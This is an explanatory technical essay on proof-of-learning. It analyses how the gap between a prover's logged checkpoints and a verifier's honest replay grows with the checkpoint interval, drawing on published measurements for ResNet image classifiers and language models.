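# How reproduction error grows with the checkpoint interval in proof-of-learning

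## What does a proof-of-learning log contain, and what is reproduction error?

Proof-of-learning is a method for checking that someone carried out the training they claim produced a machine-learning model. The prover, who trains the model, keeps a log of the run. The verifier repeats some stretches of the run from the log and compares the results with those the prover recorded. Even when the prover is honest, the results almost never match exactly, and the mismatch tends to grow with the length of the stretch. The verifier therefore has to decide in advance how much mismatch to accept.

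*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea for two uses. One is settling disputes over who trained a model. Someone who steals a finished model has the same numbers as its owner, but only the owner's computer passed through the thousands of intermediate states of training, so a record of those states is evidence of having done the work. The other use is outsourced training, where a model owner who spreads the work over other people's machines wants to know that the returned numbers come from training and that no machine has failed or cheated. In both cases, Jia and colleagues wanted checking a log to take no more work than training, and forging one to take at least as much. Later systems have kept the core of the scheme. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) replays short stretches of training in the same way to check other scientists' runs.

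### Steps, epochs and checkpoints

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training adjusts them in small steps. At each step the computer takes a batch, which is a small random group of training examples, and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on that batch. It then computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed. Finally it moves all the weights a little way against the gradient:

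new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of the move. An epoch is one full pass through the training data. The main experiments of Jia and colleagues used 50,000 small images in batches of 128, which makes 390 steps per epoch. The runs lasted 200 epochs, or 78,000 steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in the run.

Each training step depends on earlier steps only through the state they produced, which makes training a Markov process. A verifier who has the state at step 1,000 and the batches that follow can compute step 1,001 without any earlier records, and so can check a run in pieces. The state can include more than the weights. Optimizers such as Adam, a common refinement of the update rule above, also keep running averages of earlier gradients, and a replay that starts without them will not match the original run even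 if the trainer was honest. Nguyen and colleagues therefore save the optimizer's state with each checkpoint.

### What the prover records and the verifier repeats

The prover saves the weights every k steps, where k is the checkpoint interval. The k steps between two successive checkpoints make up a segment. For every step, the prover also records which training examples were in the batch, a signature of those examples (a short fingerprint that changes if the data change), and the settings, such as the learning rate. The signatures matter most when the data are private, because the prover can then withhold the data until the verifier asks for them but cannot invent a dataset afterwards to fit the log. At the end of training, the prover encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, and signs it. The prover can then publish it with a timestamp, which stops anyone else from copying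 the log and claiming to have had it first.

The verifier starts with the first checkpoint. If the prover claims to have begun from random weights, the verifier uses a statistical test to check whether those weights plausibly came from the random distribution the prover named. If the prover began from an existing model, that model needs its own log. Without this rule, a thief could take a finished model, train it for a few more steps, and present the stolen weights as the starting point.

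Then comes the replay. The verifier picks some segments (in the original scheme, those over which the weights moved furthest) and for each one:

1. loads the logged checkpoint at the start of the segment;
2. checks the training data against the signatures;
3. runs k training steps with the logged batches and settings;
4. measures the distance between the resulting weights and the next logged checkpoint.

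Before replaying the next segment, the verifier discards the replayed weights and loads a logged checkpoint again. Mismatch from one segment therefore never carries over into another, and it can build up for only k steps. Repeating the entire run from its first checkpoint would be a much worse test. *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) explains that two runs with the same starting weights and batch order can finish with vastly different weights on different hardware. The scheme relies on this noise to make the intermediate states hard for an outsider to guess, but the noise also prevents an honest replay from exactly matching the logged checkpoint.

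### Measuring the miss

The reproduction error of a segment is the distance d(W, W′) between W, the logged checkpoint at the end of the segment, and W′, the verifier's version of it. Jia and colleagues computed it with four different distances. The table gives each distance for a toy network with two weights, which are (3, 4) in the log and (4, 3) in the replay. The last two columns give the distances they found between unrelated real networks. One column is for pairs of ResNet-20 models, which sort images into 10 classes, and the other is for pairs of the much larger ResNet-50 models, which sort images into 100.

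| Distance | How to compute it | Toy example | Unrelated ResNet-20 models | Unrelated ResNet-50 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | add up the absolute differences between weights | 2 | 27,205 | 189,093 |
| ℓ2 | square the differences, add them up, take the square root | 1.41 | 71.4 | 58.2 |
| ℓ∞ | take the single largest absolute difference | 1 | 2.68 | 0.90 |
| cosine | 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

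The four distances measure different kinds of discrepancy. Tiny discrepancies in a million weights add up in ℓ1 but barely affect ℓ∞, which is the largest discrepancy in any single weight. Cosine distance depends only on direction, so it is zero between a model and a copy with every weight doubled. Raw distances also can't be meaningfully compared across networks. From ResNet-20 to ResNet-50, the distance between unrelated models rises sevenfold in ℓ1 but falls in ℓ2.

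The last two columns provide a scale for judging reproduction error. The reference distance, d_ref, is the distance between two models that share an architecture, a dataset and an initialization method, but start from different random weights and see the data in a different order. The normalized reproduction error is the largest reproduction error anywhere in a run divided by d_ref. It is 0 when every replay matches the log exactly, and 1 when the worst replay is as far from the log as two such models are from each other. Jia and colleagues found values from almost 0 for single steps to nearly 1 for an entire run of the smaller network. Using the largest error rather than the average makes sense because one failed segment is enough for the verifier to reject the whole log.

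The tolerance, δ, is the largest reproduction error that the verifier accepts. It has to satisfy

largest honest reproduction error < δ < d_ref

and the left-hand side has to be much smaller than the right, or there is no sensible place to put δ. Below the largest honest error, the verifier rejects people who did the work. Near d_ref, the verifier would accept a stranger's weights as a faithful replay. In their plain-language account Jia and colleagues put δ about two orders of magnitude below the reference distance. No single value of δ suits every run: the right one depends on the hardware, the architecture, the data, the training settings and k, so the verifier has to calibrate it before the check begins.

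Nguyen and colleagues divide a segment's error by the distance the weights moved during the replay of that segment, rather than by the reference distance d_ref. On their scale, a prover who did no training and logged the starting checkpoint a second time would have an error of 1. They replay honest segments from their own training run and set the tolerance at ten times the largest error they see, with a small minimum. Errors can't be converted between the two scales without more information, because the weights may move only a small fraction of d_ref in one segment, and an error that is negligible relative to d_ref may be most of that movement.

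With either measure, a successful check shows only that the next checkpoint is plausible, not that the logged computation leads exactly to it. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021), a paper on how to check that a model's owner has removed somebody's data from it, makes this point in passing.

### Why an honest replay misses

In exact arithmetic, the starting weights, the batches and the random seed determine the result of a training step. But computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, and round after nearly every operation, so the result of a long sum also depends on the order of the additions.

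*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using the numbers 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in FP16, a 16-bit format whose largest finite value is 65,504.

- (65,504 + −65,504) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1
- 65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 65,504 + −65,504 = 0

In the second line, the inner sum should be −65,503. At that size FP16 can represent only multiples of 32, so the computer rounds back to −65,504 and the 1 disappears. Most rounding differences in training are far smaller, a change in the last digit or so, but a training step contains very many sums, both in its matrix multiplications and in the averaging of the gradient over the batch.

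The order of addition can change between the prover's run and the verifier's because training runs on GPUs, chips that split each operation among thousands of parallel threads, and the threads finish in an unpredictable order. This affects only some GPU kernels (the small programs that each carry out one operation). Most kernels add in a fixed order. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* includes a test that multiplies the same two matrices a thousand times on one GPU and gets identical bits every time. The exceptions are kernels that let each core add its share to a running total as soon as it finishes. In language models, the common exception is in the backward pass, the half of a training step that computes the gradient, so a model can be repeatable when it answers questions but not when it trains.

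PyTorch is a widely used training library. According to its documentation page *Reproducibility* (2026), three of its four implementations of attention, the central operation in language models, have a backward pass that is not repeatable by default. Image networks mainly use convolution, and an optional feature times several convolution algorithms and keeps the fastest. Because timings fluctuate, the next run may use a different algorithm, with a different order of addition, even on the same machine.

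A verifier will often have a different machine, and then even kernels that give repeatable results on one machine produce different results. GPU models differ in the number and size of their computing units, so software divides the same multiplication differently on each. They also differ in memory timing, which changes the order in which groups of threads run. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that the standard libraries choose among many kernels according to the GPU's architecture. The specialized multiplication circuits also round differently from one hardware generation to the next. Badash and colleagues show the effect on a sum of four products whose exact value is 0.002, for which an NVIDIA A100 returns 0.0020 and an NVIDIA L40S returns 0.

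In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained on three types of GPU with the software version and random seed fixed and the library's deterministic mode switched on, but the runs still diverged. Deterministic mode makes results repeatable on one machine but does not ensure that different machines produce the same results. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) note in *OPEN-1B* that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different random sequences from the same seed. By fixing every such detail, they trained a language model whose training steps replay bit for bit on different hardware.

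Without that kind of control, the first step of a replay ends at slightly different weights from the prover's. The second step then computes its gradient at those weights and adds rounding differences of its own, and so on until the segment ends. With k = 1, the verifier returns to the logged weights after every step, so the mismatch can't build up across steps, but the prover has to store about 78,000 copies of the network for a run of 78,000 steps. With k = 390, or one checkpoint per epoch, the prover stores only about 200 copies, but each replay drifts for 390 steps before the verifier compares the result with the logged weights.

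The choice of k does not affect whether an honest prover is accepted because, as Jia and colleagues remark, the verifier sets δ to cover whatever noise there is. But a δ wide enough for 390 steps of honest drift also admits any false checkpoint within the same distance. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off in a newer scheme that compares gradients instead of weights. Longer intervals reduce what the prover must store and send, but may force the verifier to loosen the boundary to avoid rejecting honest work.

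## How large is the error after one step, a hundred steps and a whole run?

Most published measurements of honest drift come from the 2021 paper in which Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning. They measured the error with a checkpoint after every step and with none between the start and end of training, and plotted it for intervals of up to about one epoch. A second team later added values at 100 steps. All these figures are for small image classifiers and are about five years old.

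### One step against a whole run

ResNet-20 and ResNet-50 are standard image-recognition networks with 20 and 50 layers. ResNet-20 was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of color images 32 pixels square. ResNet-50 was trained on CIFAR-100, which is harder because it has ten times as many classes. Both runs lasted 200 epochs, or 78,000 steps.

The table gives the normalized reproduction error in each of the four distances. At k = 1, it is computed from the largest error among 78,000 single-step replays. At k = 78,000, there is only one replay, which repeats the whole run from the same initial weights.

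| Network | Distance | k = 1 | Whole run (k = 78,000) | Whole run, deterministic operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | ℓ1 | 0.001 | 0.974 | 0.582 |
| ResNet-20 | ℓ2 | 0.001 | 0.955 | 0.569 |
| ResNet-20 | ℓ∞ | 0.001 | 0.769 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20 | cosine | 0.0 | 0.914 | 0.46 |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ1 | 0.002 | 0.903 | 0.903 |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ2 | 0.002 | 0.815 | 0.816 |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ∞ | 0.004 | 0.532 | 0.51 |
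| ResNet-50 | cosine | 0.0 | 0.383 | 0.384 |

After one step, the worst replay of ResNet-20 differs from the original by about a thousandth of the distance between unrelated models. After the whole run, the replay is almost as far from the original as an unrelated model is, even though the two runs differed only in noise from the hardware and low-level software.

Converting the cosine row to angles puts the weights of the original ResNet-20 run and its replay about 76 degrees apart, compared with about 80 degrees for two unrelated ResNet-20 models. The ResNet-50 replay ended about 48 degrees from the original, while unrelated ResNet-50 models are about 81 degrees apart. So a replay of a full run can end up closer to the original than an unrelated model does, at least in cosine distance.

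A verifier who checks ResNet-20 one step at a time can therefore set the tolerance anywhere in a range that spans a factor of about a thousand, while one who checks the whole run at once can only set it between 0.955 and 1.

Every value in the table has the reference distance as its denominator, and that distance has been measured twice. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) retrained both networks, varying only the initial weights and the order of the data. They found average ℓ2 distances of 71.5 for ResNet-20 and 58.1 for ResNet-50, against 71.4 and 58.2 the year before. The results agree closely, but the two teams share most of their members, so the second measurement isn't independent. They also measured the length of the weight vectors, which was 55.5 for ResNet-20. Two vectors of that length at an angle of 80 degrees are about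 71 apart, so the ℓ2 and cosine reference distances are consistent.

### Deterministic operations and the learning rate

Jia and colleagues tried to reduce the noise at its source by turning on PyTorch's deterministic setting and replaying the whole run again. The last column of the table shows the result.

For ResNet-20, the setting reduced the ℓ2 error from 0.955 to 0.569 and the error in the single worst weight by more than half. For ResNet-50, the error did not improve, at 0.815 without the setting and 0.816 with it. According to the paper, most of the randomness in the larger network probably came from something the setting did not control. The setting also greatly increased the computation needed for training and lowered accuracy by over one percentage point.

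The setting left enough noise that the ResNet-20 replay ended more than half as far from its log as an unrelated model was. Had it removed every source of noise, the error would have been 0. As it worked in PyTorch at the end of 2020, the setting was nearly useless for checking a whole run.

Jia and colleagues found that saving a checkpoint once per epoch gave a smaller error for ResNet-20 than the deterministic setting did, without slowing training or hurting accuracy. The comparison is uneven because the once-per-epoch replays ran for 390 steps and the deterministic replay ran for 78,000. They do not report results for deterministic operations combined with a short interval.

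They also varied the learning rate, with the interval fixed at 12 steps. In their chart, the error stays low at every rate well below 1 and then jumps when the rate reaches 1, rather than growing in proportion to the rate. The vertical scale runs to 10 reference distances for ResNet-20 and to 200 for ResNet-50. They suggest that training becomes unstable at such a high rate, so a tiny difference leads to quite different weights within a few steps.

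An error of many reference distances after 12 steps looks more like a run that has diverged than like ordinary drift. The chart's scale runs to 10, so its flat part would look the same if the error doubled from 0.01 to 0.02. If a verifier's tolerance were 0.015, that doubling would put the error above it. The test shows that ordinary learning rates don't change the error enormously, but they could still change it by a factor of two or three.

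### From one step to one epoch

The useful intervals lie between the two extremes. Jia and colleagues cover these in a chart of the normalized error against k, which runs from 1 to about 400 steps and has a line for each of the four distances.

They conclude from this that if the prover logs one checkpoint per epoch, the error stays "substantially below" the value of about 1 for a whole run. People who train networks commonly save a checkpoint every epoch anyway, to resume after a crash or go back to the best version, so the prover would need no extra checkpoints for the log.

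The chart supports this for ResNet-20. Its vertical scale is marked only up to 0.6, and the comparison with deterministic operations puts the ℓ2 error at one epoch under 0.569. But being well below 1 is a weak requirement. At an error of 0.5, the tolerance would have to lie between half the distance to an independently trained model and the full distance, a much narrower gap than the scheme is supposed to have.

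The conclusion is doubtful for ResNet-50, although Jia and colleagues state it for both networks. The vertical scale of the ResNet-50 chart runs to 15, probably because at least one of the four lines rises far above 1. That would mean that the worst honest replay differed from the original by many times the distance between unrelated models. Any such line must be for ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞, because cosine distance never exceeds 2, and with a reference distance of 0.847 its normalized value can't exceed 2.4. A verifier using that distance could not set a sensible tolerance at an interval of one epoch.

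A replay of 390 steps can show a larger error than a replay of all 78,000, whose error was below 1 in all four distances, because of how the error is measured. The whole-run replay is compared only once, at the end, when training has settled down. The one-epoch replays are compared 200 times over the run, and the normalized error uses only the worst result. A single bad stretch near the beginning is therefore enough to produce a very high value, even if the weights later settle.

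### A second team's values at 100 steps

The chart gives no exact figures between the extremes, but some appear in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, a paper on attacking the scheme by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021). To get honest logs to compare with their false ones, they trained the same two networks on the same data, with the same batch size and number of steps, and reached 90.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 77.03% on CIFAR-100. They chose k = 100 because an interval of a full epoch would have left the verifier only one segment per epoch to check. They ran each experiment five times and averaged the results.

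The logs from honest ResNet-20 training had normalized errors of 0.027 in ℓ1, 0.033 in ℓ2, 0.028 in ℓ∞ and 0.004 in cosine distance. For ResNet-50, the values were 0.191, 0.333, 0.508 and 0.004.

In ℓ2, ResNet-50's replay error was ten times ResNet-20's over the same number of steps. ResNet-50's worst 100-step replay was about 40% as far from the log as Jia and colleagues' replay of an entire run. This is consistent with the much larger vertical scale of their ResNet-50 chart. In cosine distance, the two networks have almost the same error, so a verifier who checked only direction would see little difference between them.

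The ℓ∞ value of 0.508 for ResNet-50 may be a misprint. Zhang and colleagues describe the errors of their first, crude attack as significantly larger than the honest ones, and this holds in seven of the eight comparisons they print. The exception is ℓ∞ for ResNet-50, where the false log has 0.152 and the honest log has 0.508. If the two numbers were swapped by mistake, the honest value is 0.152.

An honest ResNet-50 log with an ℓ2 error of 0.333 would fail a tolerance of δ = 0.1 by a wide margin. It would also fail in ℓ1, and in ℓ∞ whether or not the numbers are in the right places, but it would pass in cosine distance. Fang and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues used this tolerance with k = 100 in their CIFAR-100 experiments, and they criticize it as too generous because it lets the model be 10% different after 100 steps.

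So if δ = 0.1 is a normalized tolerance in any of the other three distances, it is too strict for honest ResNet-50 training at this interval, which is the opposite of the complaint. The figure may refer to cosine distance or to a different scale, and it would be unwise to cite it as a workable setting for this network without knowing which distance it belongs to. Zhang and colleagues' test of success needs no numerical tolerance, because they count a false log as passing when its error is smaller than the honest log's.

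The two teams' results for ResNet-20 give the error at three points between a single step and the whole run. The table converts the normalized ℓ2 errors to distances using the reference distance of 71.4. The last column shows the average discrepancy per weight, which is the ℓ1 distance divided by the network's roughly 270,000 weights. For comparison, a typical weight in the trained network has a magnitude of about 0.1.

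| k | Measured by | Segments in the run | Normalized ℓ2 error | ℓ2 distance | Average discrepancy per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jia and colleagues | 78,000 | 0.001 | 0.07 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | Zhang and colleagues | 780 | 0.033 | 2.4 | 0.003 |
| 78,000 | Jia and colleagues | 1 | 0.955 | 68 | 0.1 |

A line through these points could be misleading, because the middle value comes from a different research group and part of the difference between the rows may come from the equipment. However, Zhang and colleagues describe their reproduced results as consistent with the earlier ones, which is somewhat reassuring.

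The single-step error is also imprecise. Jia and colleagues report it as 0.001, with a margin of 0.001. They round to three decimal places, so the unrounded value could be anywhere from 0.0005 to 0.0015. From rounding alone, the increase between one step and 100 steps could be anywhere from 22-fold to 67-fold. The increase from 100 steps to the whole run is known much more precisely, at about 29-fold for 780 times as many steps.

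Each honest error in the table is the largest in its run. The single-step value is the largest of 78,000 replays, so it may be far above the error of a typical step. The whole-run value comes from only one replay, so it isn't inflated in this way. A table of typical errors might therefore show a steeper rise than this one does.

The maxima probably also come from different stages of training. Zhang and colleagues found that the error is usually larger early in training than later, when the model has begun to converge. The worst single step and the worst 100 steps therefore probably occur near the start of the run, whereas the whole-run replay is compared with the log only at the end. A verifier checking only the last few epochs, for example in a dispute over who did the final training, could face a much smaller error than any of these tables suggest, but one checking the first epoch should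 not expect this.

### Newer measurements on language models

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparable curve of error against k for a language model. The ResNet results can't be soundly extrapolated to one, because ResNet-20 is some 26,000 times smaller than a language model with 7 billion weights, and the two ResNets' errors already differ tenfold at 100 steps. It is less certain that no such curve exists for training pooled across many owners' machines, or for replays on a different type of GPU. The recent literature does offer evidence about particular cases.

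A replay can reproduce training with no error. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) fine-tuned existing language models on new data using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. They trained a 7-billion-weight model and an 8-billion-weight model for 300 steps with each of three random seeds, and a 14-billion-weight model for 300 steps once. When they replayed all 2,100 steps from saved checkpoints, every step matched the original bit for bit.

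The replay of the largest model consisted of 60 segments of five steps each, but segment length doesn't affect the error when replay is exact. If each step reproduces the next state exactly, any sequence of steps also reproduces its final state exactly, so the error is zero for every k.

This outcome is very different from that of the 2021 test of deterministic operations. The 7- and 8-billion-weight models also came within 0.011 percentage points of the accuracy of ordinary runs, whereas the ResNets in the 2021 test had lost more than a point. But Xia and colleagues replayed training on the same type of GPU with the same software, and they restored the complete training state, including the optimizer's averages and the random number generator. Their runs were also short, and they trained only a small part added to each model. The result shows that zero error is attainable for large models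 under those conditions, but it doesn't measure the error when a verifier can't meet them.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated an entire pretraining run, the long first phase in which a language model learns from a large body of text. They retrained a model with 1 billion weights twice from its original random seed, using 100 billion tokens (pieces of words) each time. Both reruns started with initial weights bit-for-bit identical to the original's and saw the data in the same order. The only difference between the two reruns was GPU noise, while the original run had also used different hardware and software.

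Chang and colleagues compared the finished models mainly by behavior. They gave each one the same safety training and then tested it on over 3,000 jailbreaks, which are harmful requests written to get past a model's refusals. They tried each prompt 20 times on each model, recorded how often the model failed to refuse, and correlated these rates between models. Two copies of one pretrained model, given safety training with the examples in different orders, had a correlation of 0.984. Models pretrained on the same data from different seeds had a correlation of 0.811. The reruns from a shared seed had correlations barely above 0.811, both with the original and with each other.

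Sharing a seed made little difference once GPU noise had acted on a full pretraining run. This closely resembles the whole-run result for ResNet-20, where a replay ended up nearly as far from the original as an unrelated model. The comparison is only qualitative, because a correlation between refusal rates can't be converted into a normalized distance between weights. Two models with very different weights could still refuse the same prompts. But the pretraining result makes it unlikely that whole-run divergence was peculiar to small image networks or 2021 software.

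There is less evidence on different GPU types, and the nearest recent measurement concerns trained models answering prompts. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) compares one 1.7-billion-weight language model on two NVIDIA GPUs of the same generation, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. Both GPUs received identical requests, and the server software was designed to keep a model's output from changing with the number of requests it handles together. Even so, the model produced different tokens on the two GPUs in about 58% of calls in the main tests. Its accuracy differed by at most one percentage point in any configuration.

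These are differences in text, and a tiny numerical difference can grow when it leads a language model to pick another word and continue from it. The 58% therefore can't be used to estimate reproduction error. It does show that two closely related GPUs can produce different results often enough to matter, even before any training. A verifier replaying a segment on a different GPU from the prover's would have to allow for such differences at each of the k steps.

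## Why does the error grow, and is the growth linear?

The 2021 paper that introduced proof-of-learning explains the growing error with a theorem that the entropy of training rises linearly with the number of steps. Entropy counts the paths a noisy run could take, whereas the verifier measures how far apart two of those paths end. That distance could grow slowly, grow explosively or stop growing while entropy rises linearly, so the theorem does not show that reproduction error is proportional to the checkpoint interval k.

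### What the entropy theorem proves

Jia and colleagues write a training step as

next weights = current weights − learning rate × gradient + z

where z is the noise that hardware and low-level software add at that step. They assume that the noise is independent and identically distributed, meaning that every step draws z from the same distribution and no draw affects another. The theorem then takes three steps:

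1. Fix the batches and settings. The current weights then determine the gradient, so the only uncertain part of the next weights is z.
2. The entropy of one step, given the weights before it, is therefore the entropy of z.
3. Training is a Markov process, so the entropies of successive steps add up. The entropy of T steps is T times the entropy of z.

Entropy here is Shannon's measure of uncertainty, −Σ p log p, where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and p is the probability of each. With logarithms to base 2, a fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. If z could take only two equally likely values, 100 steps would have 100 bits of entropy, and the run could follow any of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely paths. Jia and colleagues also interpret linear growth in entropy as exponential growth in the number of possible training sequences. This is a good reason not to expect anyone to produce exactly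 the same sequence twice.

They then attribute the large error of a whole-run replay to the linear increase in entropy, but this doesn't follow. Entropy depends on how many values the noise can take and how likely each one is, not on how large the values are. A coin flip that moves a weight by 1 and a coin flip that moves it by a millionth both add one bit.

The entropy of the path also doesn't depend on how much later steps shrink or amplify an earlier deviation. For example, a network could have a single weight, and each training step could multiply the weight's deviation from its noise-free path by a fixed factor, then add or subtract 1 based on a coin flip. After 100 steps, the path has 100 bits of entropy whatever the factor is. But the size of the deviation is always below 2 with a factor of ½, typically about 10 with a factor of 1, and typically more than 10²⁹ with a factor of 2.

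The verifier compares endpoints, and the endpoint can have much less entropy than the path. With a factor of 1, the final position after 100 flips has only about 4.4 bits of entropy, because a huge number of paths end in the same place.

### A recursion for the distance

We can see how the distance grows by subtracting one step of the replay from the same step of the logged run. Both use the same batch and learning rate, so the difference after the step has three parts: the difference before the step, the learning rate times the difference between the two gradients, and the difference between the two noise terms.

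As long as the two sets of weights are close, the difference between their gradients is approximately H times the difference between the weights. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the loss curves around the current weights. With η for the learning rate and I for the identity matrix, this gives

next error ≈ (I − ηH) × current error + fresh noise

The error starts at zero because the verifier loads the logged checkpoint. Each step then adds new noise and transforms the error left from earlier steps. For optimizers that keep running averages, the error must also include the differences in those averages, but the recursion has the same form.

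What happens to old error depends on the curvature in its direction. In a direction with curvature h, each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηh. At a learning rate of 0.1:

- h = 5 gives a factor of 0.5. The loss is bowl-shaped in this direction, and both runs roll toward the same bottom.
- h = 0 gives a factor of 1. The loss has no curvature in this direction, and old error stays as it is.
- h = −0.1 gives a factor of 1.01. The loss curves downward on both sides, as on a ridge, and the runs move apart.
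- h = 20.1 gives a factor of −1.01. The bowl is so steep that each step overshoots the bottom and lands slightly further up the other side.

Negative curvature and strongly positive curvature can therefore both amplify an error. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) derive the corresponding result for a single small disturbance with no further noise. In the linear approximation, the size of the disturbance can grow as e^(λt), where t is the number of steps and the rate λ depends on the curvature.

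### Four patterns of growth

Suppose each step adds noise of size 1. If the noise is independent across steps and training neither amplifies nor shrinks it, the contributions partly cancel. Their squares add on average, so the error after k steps is about √k. A constant bias of size 1 pushes in the same direction at every step, so the error is k. If training amplifies earlier errors, the total eventually grows exponentially. If training shrinks them, the total levels off once each step removes as much old error as it adds new error.

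The table gives the typical error for both kinds of noise.

| Old error multiplied each step by | Independent noise, k = 100 | Independent noise, k = 390 | Constant bias, k = 100 | Constant bias, k = 390 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (contraction) | 6.6 | 7.1 | 63 | 98 |
| 1 (neither) | 10 | 20 | 100 | 390 |
| 1.01 (amplification) | 18 | 340 | 170 | 4,700 |

If a constant bias is added at each step and the existing error grows by 1% a step, the total error after k steps is (1.01^k − 1) / 0.01 times the bias. Growth of 1% a step multiplies an existing error by 2.7 over 100 steps and by 48 over an epoch of 390. If the existing error instead shrinks by 1% a step, the total never exceeds 100 times the bias, however long the segment.

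Lengthening the interval from 100 steps to a full epoch could leave the error nearly unchanged, double it, roughly quadruple it or multiply it by almost 30. A real network has many directions with different curvatures, so its error can follow several of these patterns at once. Over a long enough segment, the direction with the strongest amplification contributes most of the error, even if it contributed almost nothing at first.

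It is hard to predict whether rounding acts as independent noise or as a bias. Threads finishing in random order should produce errors that mostly cancel. Two GPU models that round differently could produce the same discrepancy every time someone repeats a given step. This would be a constant bias in the table's sense only if the discrepancy also pointed in a similar direction from one step to the next.

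### Comparison with the ResNet-20 measurements

For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the measured normalized ℓ2 error is 0.001 at one step, 0.033 at 100 steps and 0.955 for the whole run. The last two are 33 and 955 times the single-step error.

Independent noise without amplification can't explain these numbers. The published single-step error is the largest in the run, and even if every step were that noisy, the typical error would be 10 times that value at 100 steps and 279 times at 78,000. Even if the true single-step error were 0.0015 before rounding, the predictions would be 0.015 and 0.42, less than half of what the two teams measured. Either the noise has a consistent direction over many steps, or training amplifies it, or both. The error measured at 100 steps is about a third of what a constant bias as large as the worst step would produce without amplification.

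Between 100 steps and the whole run, k rises 780-fold and the error rises about 29-fold, close to the square root of 780, which is 28. This match probably doesn't confirm the √k pattern, because the whole-run error is close to a ceiling. If the error grew in proportion to k from its value at 100 steps, it would reach the whole-run value of 0.955 after about 2,900 steps, or seven and a half epochs. It could then stay there for the remaining 75,000 steps and give the same whole-run result. Faster growth would reach the ceiling sooner and also give that result.

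The ceiling exists because the recursion holds only for small errors. Once the replay is far enough from the log, the curvature around its weights differs from the curvature around the logged ones, and the old error no longer predicts the new one. But the replay is still training on the same task, and its final weight vector has about the usual length. Two vectors of the length that Fang and colleagues measured for ResNet-20 would be about 78 apart if their directions were unrelated, slightly more than the 71.5 between independently trained models. A replay that shares only the architecture, data and training recipe with the log should end up about that far from it, and the whole-run replay was 68 away.

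The same limit appears in studies that treat training as a dynamical system. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) notes that the distance between two initially close runs takes a finite time to reach the size of the attractor (the region in which the runs stay). An estimate of exponential growth has to use the part of the runs before that point.

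The error over short segments has a second, lower limit. The replay and the logged run start from the same weights, so the distance between their endpoints can't exceed the sum of the distances each has moved. If the logged run barely moves the weights during a segment, the error can be large only if the replay moves them far.

The whole-run value is so close to the ceiling that we can learn little from it about growth. That leaves only the values at one step and 100 steps, and many mechanisms fit both. Here are three that give an error of 33 at k = 100, with their predictions for an epoch. As before, each step adds noise of total size 1.

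| Mechanism | k = 100 | k = 390 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bias, with old error shrinking by 2.85% a step | 33 | 35 |
| Independent noise plus a constant bias a third as large, no amplification | 33 | 125 |
| Independent noise, with old error growing by 1.9% a step | 33 | 7,900 |

The normalized errors predicted for one epoch are 0.035, 0.125 and 7.9. The last is far above the ceiling, and the ℓ2 error at one epoch is below 0.569 in the published ResNet-20 results, so amplification at that rate would have to slow down before the epoch ended. The error from the contracting bias would stay at 0.035, so something else would have to produce the whole-run error. These objections don't establish which mechanism governs the first few hundred steps, the range that matters for choosing k. The error at one epoch could be almost the same as at 100 steps or more than ten times as large.

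### Evidence for amplification

A separate estimate of the fresh noise suggests that amplification matters at some point during training. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) measures the error of single-step replays for four small networks, including a convolutional network with 5.7 million weights trained on CIFAR-10, and reports the largest ℓ2 distance over ten repetitions.

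With ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the errors were at most about 10⁻⁶. Batch sizes from 50 to 2,000 made little difference, and larger networks did not have consistently larger errors. Training partly in 16-bit formats raised the error to as much as 6 × 10⁻⁴. For a small digit-recognition network, replaying on a different GPU model raised the error from about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷. With deterministic operations, the error was exactly zero on the same GPU but about 10⁻⁶ between GPU models, larger than without deterministic operations.

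If each training step of ResNet-20 introduced an error of 0.000001, the errors from 78,000 steps would add up to 0.078 if they all pointed in the same direction. The whole-run replay differed from the original by almost 900 times that much. Errors this small can't produce the observed divergence by accumulation alone, so training would have to amplify them.

But Jia and colleagues' largest single-step error for ResNet-20 corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, which is 70,000 times larger than 0.000001. The networks, learning rates and software differ, and the 0.07 is the maximum over 78,000 steps, any one of which could be unusual. Even so, the gap is surprisingly large for ordinary rounding. A replay could produce errors of this size if it restored the weights but not something else, such as the optimizer's running averages or the random cropping of images. Jia and colleagues attribute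 the noise to hardware and low-level libraries, but the published numbers don't establish the cause. The cause would affect the growth law as well as the starting value, because a missing running average pushes several consecutive steps in a related direction.

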